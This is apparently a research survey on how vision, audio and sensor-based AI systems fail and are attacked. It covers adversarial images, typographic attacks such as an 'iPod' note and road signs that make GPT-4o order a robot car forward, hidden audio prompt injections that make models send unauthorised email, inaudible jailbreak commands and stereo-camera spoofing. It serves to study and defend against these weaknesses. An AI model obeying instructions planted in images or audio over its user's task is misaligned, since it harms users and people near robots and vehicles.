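In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used a weaker filter. They wrote easy questions and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. They then grouped the questions into 136 families of four, each with one original and three close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

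The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues gave credit for a family of four question variants only if the model answered all four correctly on repeated attempts. By that measure, the five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the five, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

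The consistency scores also show that errors are concentrated in particular families. If each variant gets four attempts, a model needs 16 correct answers to pass a family. With 97% accuracy and errors scattered at random, it would pass only about 61% of families, but the measured average is much higher. A model that gets one of these questions wrong is therefore more likely than usual to get it or a close variant wrong again.

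Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. Errors about position, direction or path made up 31% and miscounting 23%, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Pictures accompany 316 of the 544 questions (58%), which explains some of the 73%. Even so, questions with pictures must have produced wrong answers at least about twice as often as text-only questions. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual errors than with errors on text.

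Researchers keep building new tests from whatever current models get wrong, so each new test starts with low scores, however much the models have improved. Low scores on two different tests are therefore weak evidence that a blind spot has persisted. Running the same questions on successive models, as Guo and colleagues did, gives better evidence, and in that comparison the errors are becoming less common. Even this method can overstate improvement if the questions were chosen because older models had failed them, since a new model with the same overall ability might fail different questions.

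### Altered images that also sway people

Some images altered to fool machines also affect people, although comparisons usually treat human vision as the standard. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered pictures to fool a group of image classifiers, changing each pixel's color values by at most 32 on a 255-point scale. They showed people each picture for less than a tenth of a second, covered it with a distracting pattern, and asked them to choose quickly between two labels, such as cat and dog.

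People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. The alteration caused fewer mistakes when the researchers flipped it upside down before adding it to the picture, so lower image quality alone does not explain the effect. When the picture showed neither of the two options, the alteration made people more likely to choose the one the researchers had targeted.

The short viewing time might have explained the effect, so Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two altered versions of the same picture side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed something else. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. This preference was detectable even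 when no pixel had changed by more than 2 of the 255 brightness steps.

A slight preference in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than a misreading. Someone who picks one picture of a vase as more cat-like still sees a vase, while a classifier shown the same picture may confidently label it a cat. These two experiments show that people and machines are both somewhat sensitive to the same patterns, but they do not show that people are equally easy to fool.

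Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found a much stronger effect in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023). Small alterations designed using ordinary networks hardly changed people's judgements of what the pictures showed. Alterations designed using adversarially trained networks, kept within the same limit, often led people to report a different object and could steer them towards a category the researchers had chosen. These alterations disrupted people's judgements almost as much as they disrupted the adversarially trained networks' classifications.

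This fits the idea that adversarial training makes a network rely on patterns that people also use. An attack on such a network has to change those patterns, which people can see. That idea would also help explain the plateau on CIFAR-10, where people misread many of the images that fooled the best classifier.

### When an ordinary error becomes exploitable

Most ordinary errors are of little use to anyone who wants to mislead a model, because an exploitable error must be repeatable, predictable and easy to cause.

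An error is repeatable if the same kind of scene produces it again. *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that many errors are partly repeatable, since they cluster in particular families of questions. But the five best models passed every family when they needed only one success in four attempts. Someone relying on such an error could not be sure it would occur on a given occasion, and a system that asked the same question several times might catch it. To remain exploitable, the error also has to survive model updates, and the rising scores in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* suggest that many will not.

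An error is predictable if an outsider can tell in advance what the model will report. The undercounting that Zhang and colleagues found is fairly predictable, because the shortfall grows as the scene gets more crowded. The tendency to report no difference between two pictures is also fairly predictable. Failures to trace a path are less predictable. The models failed almost every time, but an outsider could not easily tell which wrong path they would report. Someone could therefore use this weakness to make a model wrong, but not easily to make it reach a particular false conclusion.

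The harm from an ordinary visual error depends mainly on who controls the scene. These errors require no access to the model and no altered file, and a blurred robot camera can cause one. But to exploit such an error, an outsider must be able to create the conditions for it, and the system must act on the mistaken judgement. For example, a model's failure to trace a tangled rope has no practical effect if the system makes no decision based on it.

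Altered digital images give an attacker far more control than undercounting does. Nie and colleagues could usually make frontier models describe a false scene of their choosing, but they had to send the models altered files. Ordinary errors can also occur when a model views a scene through its own camera.

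## Misleading text in images

A typographic attack misleads a model with words placed in the scene or image. A person who reads the label "iPod" on an apple still knows it is an apple. Words can mislead a model only if it can read them, so this weakness appeared as models improved.

### How CLIP learned to read

In 2021, OpenAI researchers found that a handwritten note in a photograph could make CLIP misidentify the object shown. The Decoder reported that CLIP identified an apple with an "iPod" note as an iPod. OpenAI pointed out that the attack needs only pen and paper. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, CLIP's developer, with first noticing that the model was learning to read.

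CLIP has one encoder for pictures and another for text. It was trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web to produce similar outputs for a picture and its own caption, and dissimilar outputs for mismatched pairs. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the name on a shop front, so reading those words probably helps CLIP match pictures to captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a list of labels and picks the closest. If the photograph shows an apple with a note on it reading "iPod", the apple's appearance favours the label "apple" and the note favours "iPod", and CLIP isn't trained to give the object more weight than the text.

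OpenAI also found single units inside CLIP that respond to both a thing and its written name. One responds to spiders, the word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP label the dog a piggy bank.

Larger versions of CLIP also recognize written words in images. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to identify the word written on an image from CLIP's internal activity. Using activity from the final layer, the classifier was more than 99% accurate for every model size they tested. Information about the object in the image built up gradually from layer to layer, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network.

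### Size, training data and misnamed objects

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed hundreds of kinds of object, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They made a copy of each of the 1,162 photographs with the writing covered. Each model then had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. Across 99 CLIP-type models, visible writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

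The drop in accuracy was not noticeably related to the number of parameters. Among six models trained on the same two billion images, a small one did best, with 74.7% accuracy on photographs containing misleading text, and the largest came second, with 70.9%. Models that divide a picture into smaller patches tended to do worse, perhaps because they can make out the text better.

The amount of training mattered far more. Thirteen of the 99 models had trained on only about 13 million or 128 million examples, and none lost more than 0.6 points. Without these models, the average drop would be about 30 points. More training made one network design better at recognizing objects but worse when a misleading word was visible. Trained on about 128 million examples, it scored 89.8% with the writing covered and 90.6% with it visible. Trained on about 13 billion examples from the same series of datasets,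 it scored 98.9% and 79.3%. The models with little training probably could not read handwriting, although Westerhoff and colleagues did not test this directly.

The choice of training images also mattered. Westerhoff and colleagues compared versions of one network trained on ten different datasets and found that accuracy on the attacked photographs ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. One dataset was selected from a larger pool using one of OpenAI's original CLIP models, which are among the most easily misled. Training on this selection instead of the whole pool reduced accuracy from 88.7% to 71.2%.

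Multimodal models show a different pattern.

| Model | Accuracy, writing covered | Accuracy, writing visible | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 97.2% | 58.1% | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1% | 52.0% | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% | 15.8 |
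| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

The three LLaVA versions share a vision encoder that lost 65 points when Westerhoff and colleagues tested it alone. The encoder must still have passed on information about the object, which the largest language model used better than the smaller ones did. Unlike a pixel-level attack, which can corrupt that information, a note leaves the object visible.

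Larger models are not consistently better at resisting misleading text. In both the LLaVA and Gemma families, the mid-sized model did no better than the smallest. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, lost 28 points, twice as many as the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA.

Two simple remedies failed. Westerhoff and colleagues built a version of LLaVA with an encoder that had lost only 25 points when tested on its own, but the complete model resisted the notes no better than before. Prompts that warned models about typographic attacks also made almost no difference.

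### When the picture leaves room for doubt

*Typographic Attack Against VLM-Based AI-Generated Image Detection* (Lee, Kim and Lee, September 2026) seems to contradict the finding that larger language models help. The researchers asked models whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. They added one of four misleading cues to each picture: a label, an instruction, a file path or a company logo. They used random words as a control.

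Lee and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 100 real and 100 AI-generated pictures. The attack success rates in the table are averages over the four misleading cues.

| | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 70.0% | 74.5% | 84.0% |
| Success in making real pictures seem AI-generated | 67.8% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| Success in making AI-generated pictures seem real | 59.0% | 53.8% | 57.1% |

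Lee and colleagues emphasize that one of the two larger models was the most vulnerable in seven of ten comparisons. This is weak evidence that vulnerability grows with model size, because chance alone would produce six or seven. On average, larger models were clearly more vulnerable only to being pushed towards "AI-generated", and almost all of that increase comes between 4 and 9 billion parameters. Part of it may reflect a change in the models' default answers, since the smallest model tended to call pictures real, which made it harder to push in that direction.

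The results for explicit instructions better support the claim that larger models are more vulnerable. The instructions succeeded 74% of the time against the smallest model, on both real and AI-generated pictures. Against the largest model, they succeeded 98% of the time on real pictures and 86% on AI-generated ones, though the increase on AI-generated pictures could be due to chance. If the models still misjudged every picture they had misjudged before the attack, the smallest model would have judged about 18% of all pictures correctly under attack and the largest about 7%, even though the largest was more accurate without the attack.

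The two studies set different tasks. An apple is easy to recognize, so a capable model doesn't need the note. It can be hard to tell from the picture alone whether a photograph is real, and a file path looks like relevant evidence. Lee and colleagues also added the correct answer as text to pictures that one specialized detector had misjudged. The detector then corrected 64% of its errors, compared with 38% when they added random words. For a second detector, the figures were 61% and 15%. Words therefore seem to have most influence when the visual evidence is weak, even in a model that reads and sees well.

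For models that could answer either directly or after reasoning, the attack succeeded more often with reasoning in 42 of 48 comparisons. In some cases, the model's written reasoning included the misleading text as evidence.

### Text as an instruction

In *SCAM*, the word on the note made a model name the wrong object. Text in an image can also contain instructions, and a model that names objects correctly may still obey them. To obey them, it must be able to follow instructions as well as read.

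In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), who work at Cisco, compared how often four models complied with 1,000 harmful requests shown as pictures of text and with the same requests typed as ordinary text.

| Model | Typed request | Request in an image, highest rate | Request in an image, smallest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
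| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 48.9% | 48.2% | 23.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | 15.0% |

Every model complied least when the text was very small, and heavy blurring also reduced compliance. So this weakness, too, depends on the model being able to read the text. Once the text was large enough to read, compliance varied much more between models than between text sizes. Mistral Large 3 is far larger than the Qwen model and complied much more often, while GPT-4o rarely complied. Differences in safety training are a more likely explanation than model size.

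Balakrishnan and colleagues told each model to follow the instructions in the image, so these rates show whether models refuse a harmful request, not how often they would abandon a user's task to obey a sign. They also turned off the extra safety filters for the three commercial models, so a finished product might comply less often.

### Printed signs and robots

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether signs could change the decisions of models that control vehicles. They used GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the physical test, another vehicle blocked a small robot car's way, so the correct command was to stop. The test took place in the corridors of a university building, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*.

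Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed about 4% of the time. This rose to 88% with a printed sign on the other vehicle and 93% with one beside the route. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with the sign on the vehicle and 42% with the sign beside the route. These rates come from photographs taken in different positions and lighting, so they measure the models' commands, not collisions.

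GPT-4o had lost less than three points in *SCAM*, where words could only make it misname an object. In the car test, it recognized the obstacle and mentioned the risk of a collision, but still relied on the sign and concluded that moving forward was safe. Burbano and colleagues found that their signs worked better on GPT-4o than on InternVL in pictures they had not used to design the signs. They attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate that effect.

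The paper's most quoted figure is a success rate of up to 95.5% in aerial tracking, although its detailed results show about 92% for both models. In this task, false lettering on a civilian car made a drone system mistake it for the police car it was looking for. A person looking from the air might also believe the lettering, so this is weaker evidence of an error that only machines make. On driving photographs, the signs changed GPT-4o's decision 82% of the time. In a simulated emergency landing, they diverted a drone to an unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

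These results apply to an attacker who knows the robot's task and its standing instructions and can test signs on the same model in advance. Ordinary signs often failed. GPT-4o is now an old model, and no comparable physical test shows whether newer models would make the same decisions.

When a robot misnames an object, it can also act on the mistake. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) simulated a household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and carry it to another place. They added a sticker with the object's name to each scene. In 40 of 59 trials (67.8%), the robot picked up the wrong thing, usually the sticker itself. It had stored the wrong label in its map of the room and did not recheck it before picking anything up.

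The robot was simulated and not very capable. Iranmanesh and Liu chose the 59 trials, out of 1,199, in which it had completed all or nearly all of the task without a sticker. It had fully succeeded in only ten. The robot's standard software was not vulnerable to written words, because its object detector does not match pictures with text in the way CLIP does. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to represent newer robots that can search for any object a user names. Their result therefore shows the risk of using CLIP for this purpose, not how often household robots in general would fail.

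### Defences

One way to remove the weakness is to stop the model from reading. Hufe and colleagues did this in CLIP by switching off the attention heads, components that move information around the network, that pass on written information. These made up at most about a tenth of the model's attention heads. On one test, this raised accuracy on attacked images by up to 22 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one point. They recommend it for uses where reading matters little, such as diagnosing skin lesions. It would not suit a driverless car, which has to read road signs and sometimes signs held by people directing traffic.

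If a model needs to read text, developers can instead train it to ignore commands from untrusted sources. These commands, called prompt injections, can appear in web pages, documents and screenshots. Published success rates for these attacks usually combine these formats, so they are only indirect evidence about text in images. The closest evidence comes from models that operate a computer through its screen.

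VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in nearly every case by then, so some cases must be much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

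Later models have done better. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder, though the attacks' true success rate could still be about 2%. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which had a rate of 2.8%. This suggests specific training matters more than general ability. But the improvement has not been steady. Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.7 before safeguards, according to an Anthropic report cited by cozypet, a personal website.

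Attackers can try many times. Anthropic has said that even a 1% success rate carries meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune.

Training against hidden commands may not help when text misleads a model without telling it to do anything. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, but in Lee and colleagues' tests, a misleading file path still made Sonnet 5 call real photographs AI-generated 97% of the time on one set of pictures and 95% on another.

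## Speech and audio systems

Spoken words can mislead an AI system just as written ones can. A system that takes audio input may also pick up words that nobody nearby can hear.

### From sound to text

A microphone converts changes in air pressure into an electrical signal, which the device amplifies, filters and records as a list of numbers. A speech recogniser receives only those numbers. In OpenAI's Whisper, introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), an encoder turns the recording into an internal summary, and a decoder then writes the transcript one word piece at a time. The decoder chooses each piece using both the encoder's summary and the text it has already written, and stops when it produces an end-of-transcript marker.

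An audio language model encodes sound and passes it to a language model, along with any typed request. It can answer questions about a recording or hold a conversation, and some commercial versions can also search the web or send email. Many voice assistants instead transcribe speech with a recogniser and give the transcript to an ordinary language model.

Both designs can fail in three ways. The microphone may register a signal that people cannot hear. An attacker may make small changes to audible sound that make the model recognize the wrong words. Noise, accents and silence can cause errors without any attacker. An audio language model can also fail by treating words in a recording as instructions.

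### Whisper under noise and under attack

Whisper is useful for comparing model sizes because its five original multilingual versions were trained on the same roughly 680,000 hours of recordings. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested these versions on 75 audiobook recordings and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. This rate can exceed 100%.

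The table compares two kinds of added noise. The random noise was as powerful as the speech. The attack noise, designed with full access to each model, had a ten-thousandth of the speech's power.

| Whisper version | Parameters | Word error rate, unaltered speech | With strong random noise | With faint attack noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Base | 74 million | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
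| Small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Large | 1.55 billion | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

Larger versions were more robust to both kinds of noise. But the attack still raised the largest version's error rate about twentyfold, and doubling the parameters from medium to large improved robustness only slightly.

Whisper's huge training set seems to have helped only with random noise. Olivier and Raj also tested a SpeechBrain model with 165 million parameters, trained only on the audiobook collection used in the test, about 1,000 hours of speech. Under random noise, its error rate was 89.1%, compared with 52.0% for Whisper small. Under attack, their error rates were nearly equal, at 63.2% and 61.5%. Image models showed a similar difference between random changes and deliberate attacks.

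Olivier and Raj then tried to make Whisper transcribe a sentence of their choosing. They succeeded with 14 of 17 recordings for both the tiny and the large version, and with nine for the small one. The successful attacks on the large version used about ten times as much noise power as those on the tiny one. The large version's success rate may be too high. Olivier and Raj say they count only attacks with noise below a thousandth of the speech's power, but the average noise power they report for the large version is about twice that limit.

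*Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma et al., 2024) tested whether one short sound could disrupt the transcription of any recording. A 0.64-second clip placed before the speech made Whisper return an empty transcript for 97.8% to 99.7% of recordings. This held for eight versions of Whisper, from tiny to medium, each with its own clip. A listener would probably hear a brief burst of static followed by normal speech.

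Size made almost no difference in that test, perhaps because the attack was strong enough to overwhelm every version. Size mattered more when the attack was weaker. Raina and colleagues also tried the same clips while Whisper translated speech from four languages into English, a task the clips were not designed for. Average success was 96% for the tiny version, 46% for base, 54% for small and 25% for medium. Making the clips shorter or quieter also tended to reduce success more for larger versions.

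*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) compared Whisper with other model families. The table shows the rise in word error rate, in percentage points. The column for everyday conditions covers accents, noise, echo and similar difficulties. It gives more weight to errors on slightly degraded recordings, so its figures can be compared only with each other.

| Model | Everyday conditions | Attack made for each recording | One attack for all recordings |
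|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base | 33.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| Whisper medium | 15.4 | 56.6 | 3.7 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

The wav2vec model, from another family of speech recognisers, did worst of the four in everyday conditions but best against attacks made for each recording. Performance in noise is therefore a poor guide to attack resistance across different designs. Within the Whisper family, larger models usually did better on both, except that the single attack used on all recordings harmed the smaller versions less. Shah and colleagues found that, across all the models they tested, more parameters went with greater robustness, while more training data made little difference.

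Olivier and Raj tested a simple defence, adding random noise to each recording before transcription. It cut Whisper base's error rate under the faint attack from 80.4% to 21.4%, but raised its error rate on unaltered speech from 3.4% to 9.6%, a serious drawback for a product that mostly handles ordinary speech.

All these attacks used digital files. Olivier and Raj say their main attacks could not yet be played through the air while someone was speaking, partly because each recording needed its own noise.

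### Text from silence

Errors on ordinary speech fall fairly predictably with scale. *OWLS* (2025) models the word error rate as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data or the training computation. Under such a law, each tenfold increase in one of these reduces the error rate by the same proportion.

Whisper can produce fluent sentences from recordings without speech, because some of the internet recordings it was trained on were music, silence or background noise paired with unrelated text. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tested Whisper on 26,963 clips without speech. Its built-in check wrongly accepted 72.6% of them as speech in the small version and 86.9% in large-v3.

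The larger model, large-v3, did worse here, but it is also a later release, so size may not be the cause. Aparin and colleagues targeted this error by adjusting the encoder's internal activity, without retraining the model. This reduced the rates to 14.1% and 27.3%, with only a slight loss of accuracy on real speech.

Attacks can also make a speech recogniser produce text unrelated to the recording. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) found that attacks increased such text more than natural changes in recording conditions did in every model tested.

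### Hidden instructions for audio language models

In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered sound clips so that models would follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. They tested 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, supplying the clips as files and using full access to each model. Average success ranged from 79% to 96% depending on the attacker's aim, such as making the model refuse a harmless request or send an unauthorised email.

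Chen and colleagues conclude that models are vulnerable regardless of scale. This fits the 13 models they tested, but those models also differ in design and training, so the test cannot isolate the effect of size. SpeechGPT, the most resistant, has 7 billion parameters, about as many as most of the others, yet attacks on it succeeded only 15% to 42% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute its resistance to its coarse representation of sound, which has only 1,000 distinct units, compared with more than 16,300 in two similar models.

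They also sent altered files to three commercial systems. Across six attack goals, the average success rate was 72% against Mistral's Voxtral Mini, which has a 3-billion-parameter language model, and 45% against Voxtral Small, which has a 24-billion-parameter one. The comparison is biased in favour of the larger system, because the team made the files using an open copy of Mini and kept only those that worked on it. The attack still often transferred to Small, which has the same audio encoder, just as image attacks can transfer between systems that share a vision encoder.

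Chen and colleagues judged how noticeable the changes were from numerical measures of sound quality, not from a test with listeners.

In a separate test, a related attack worked when played aloud in a room. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) describes how researchers played specially designed noise from a laptop and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio. One version of the attack succeeded 70% of the time. The test used only one model, so it doesn't show whether model size makes a difference.

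Text can override what an audio language model hears, much as a written label can override what an image model sees. *When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025) tested models on sounds paired with misleading text. Nearly doubling the size of one model, SALMONN, from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters did not improve its accuracy at identifying vocal sounds under these conditions, which was 25.1% for the smaller version and 24.4% for the larger.

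### Voice agents on noisy calls

Voice agents hold spoken conversations and carry out tasks such as changing an order. Two studies from 2026 tested them with simulated callers, whose speech and background noise reached the agents as digital audio.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from three companies on 278 customer-service tasks. The realistic calls included noise, varied accents and interruptions.

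| Agent | Tasks completed, clear calls | Tasks completed, realistic calls |
|---|---|---|
| xAI Grok voice agent | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI gpt-realtime-1.5 | 49% | 35% |
| Google Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | 31% | 26% |

GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text, so most of the shortfall was already present on clear calls. On the retail tasks, where Ray and colleagues tested each difficulty separately, accents lowered scores more than noise did on average. Accents lowered the xAI agent's score by 18 points, OpenAI's by 11 and Google's by only one. OpenAI's agent scored highest on clear retail calls, at 71%, but also dropped the most on realistic ones, to 45%.

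Some of these failures were not perceptual. Ray and colleagues examined 48 failed calls on tasks that most agents completed on clear calls but not on realistic ones. Faulty transcription caused 16 and faulty reasoning another 16. Agents often got a name or email address wrong even when the caller spelled it out.

In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 systems on calls to an electricity company. The systems completed 38.7% of calls without background sound and 41.4% with street noise, but only 8.6% with a television playing. Some systems replied to speech from the television or stopped talking when they heard it. Someone could easily trigger this weakness on purpose, but doing so would make the call fail rather than produce an outcome they chose. Settings account for part of the weakness, since at least two of the systems ran without noise reduction. The study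 did not measure how well people would handle the same calls.

The 14 systems included two pairs of older and newer versions. Gemini 3.8 Live completed 40.1% of all calls, compared with 25.6% for Gemini 3.1 Live, a difference too large to attribute to chance. OpenAI's Realtime 2.1 completed 37.9%, compared with 33.6% for the earlier Realtime, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates reflect every kind of failure, so a newer version may have improved by following company policy more reliably rather than by hearing better.

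None of these studies varies the size of an audio language model or voice agent while keeping everything else the same. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) tests a defence on three large speech models but makes comparisons only within each model. The Whisper results, the best available guide, suggest that a larger model will make fewer errors under an attack of fixed strength but remain vulnerable to a stronger one. They cover models of up to 1.55 billion parameters, so applying them to much larger systems that also follow instructions is a guess.

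### Signals that only the microphone registers

A microphone does not respond in exact proportion to the sound it receives, so a signal too high-pitched for people to hear can leave ordinary speech in the recording. *SUAD* (2025) describes two early demonstrations of this that worked from up to 1.75 and 3.5 metres away. *MetaGuardian* (2025) reports that a laser aimed at a microphone can also inject commands, from more than 100 metres away.

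Early inaudible attacks usually needed special equipment. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary loudspeakers to play hidden requests designed to get round a model's safety rules. xAI's Grok-4 complied 78% of the time when the loudspeaker was one metre from the microphone and 76% at four metres. When 32 people tried to tell recordings with a hidden request from those without one, they were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, depending on the background sound, compared with 50% for guessing.

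In tests with added background noise, the word error rate for the hidden speech was only about 2% to 4%. The recogniser was working correctly, because the recording contained those words. A larger model would have no error to correct, and a more accurate one might transcribe the hidden speech even better. The fault is in the sensor, as it is when sound disturbs a drone's motion sensors.

A model can still limit the harm by refusing a dangerous request or asking for confirmation before it acts. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Voxtral Mini often asked before sending an email, which reduced that attack's success rate to 59%. But a model has little reason to refuse a command that sounds harmless, and an attacker who can inject one sentence might also be able to inject the confirmation.

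Preventing the false signal requires changes to the device. *MetaGuardian* notes that a filter placed before the amplifier can weaken inaudible commands, but that commercial microphones are difficult to modify. Software could instead search recordings for traces of the original high-pitched signal, but only one of the three devices that Ling and colleagues examined preserved those traces. The other two filtered them out but kept the speech that the signal had produced, so the search would find nothing in their recordings.

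## Sensor spoofing tests on cars, drones and robots

A microphone can turn an inaudible signal into ordinary speech, so the recording is wrong before a speech recogniser processes it. Cameras, laser scanners, radar and satellite receivers can also register false signals as real. Vehicles and robots act on these readings, so a false one can lead to a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop.

### What the sensors measure

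A camera records the light arriving from each direction. It captures colour and fine detail, such as the words on a sign, but it does not measure distance, which software has to estimate from the image.

Lidar measures distance directly. It sends out infrared laser pulses and times their reflections:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

Lidar builds a three-dimensional set of points by sending light pulses in many directions and timing their reflections. A reflection that returns after 133 billionths of a second comes from an object 20 metres away. If the sensor receives light from another source after half that time and treats it as a reflection, it reports an object at 10 metres.

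Radar uses radio waves instead of light and also measures an object's speed from the change in frequency of the reflected waves. It works well in fog and rain but captures less detail than cameras or lidar, according to *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on driverless cars (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026).

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a timing error that small changes the measured distance to a satellite by about 300 metres. Vehicles usually combine the calculated position with readings from accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure acceleration and rotation.

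A driverless car's software first identifies surrounding objects, then plans a path, then controls the steering and brakes. Khan and colleagues note that each stage relies on the previous one being correct.

If a false signal produces exactly the same sensor readings as a real obstacle, no model can tell the two apart from those readings alone. But false signals are seldom perfect copies, and most vehicles have other sensors to compare. Experiments are needed to show how much these imperfections and additional sensors help models detect spoofing.

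### Stereo cameras and false distances

A stereo camera estimates distance with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same object in both images and measures how far its position shifts from one to the other:

distance = k / shift

The constant k depends on the lenses and the spacing of the cameras. If k is 100 and the shift is 5 pixels, the object is 20 metres away.

A repeating pattern, such as the bars of a fence, contains many patches that look alike, so the software may match the wrong ones. In this example, an error of 2.5 pixels in one direction puts the object at 40 metres, and the same error in the other direction puts it at about 13 metres. An error that makes the object seem farther away therefore changes the estimated distance much more than an equal error that makes it seem closer.

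Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can cause such errors deliberately. On one commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. They also tested a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks that estimate depth, and a model that combines stereo images with lidar. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that the same underlying weakness appeared across the sensors, algorithms and AI models tested.

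In a driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The attack also worked in simulation at speeds up to 40 km/h. These are city speeds, so the results may not apply to motorways, where a car has to detect obstacles from farther away.

A driving program could ignore obstacles that appear for only half a second, but this would also delay braking for real obstacles. At 40 km/h, a car travels about 5.6 metres in half a second.

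Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, warns that the same errors can happen naturally, without an attacker. A person looking at a car behind a striped fence can also judge its distance from its apparent size and from where its wheels meet the road. Those clues remain in the camera images, so a better depth model could in principle use them. The three neural networks tested had learned to estimate depth from examples, but this did not protect them. The study did not compare small and large versions of the same network, so it does not show whether size would help.

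Existing defences failed, so Bhupathiraju and colleagues proposed one that uses the similarity between image patches to detect and suppress doubtful distance estimates. For traditional algorithms, the software recognizes repeating patterns and avoids choosing the wrong match. For neural networks, the team changed the models themselves, which Rampazzi contrasts with simply adding data or using "a more fancy AI model". Both fixes are software changes, which suggests that the cameras had recorded enough information to avoid at least some of the errors. Other researchers have yet to show whether the defence survives attacks designed to defeat it, a test that many image defences have failed.

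### Lidar, road signs and lane markings

A detection model can misidentify an object that lidar has measured correctly. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which detection models mistook 3D-printed objects for vehicles. The lidar had recorded the objects' real shapes and positions, so the error came from the models.

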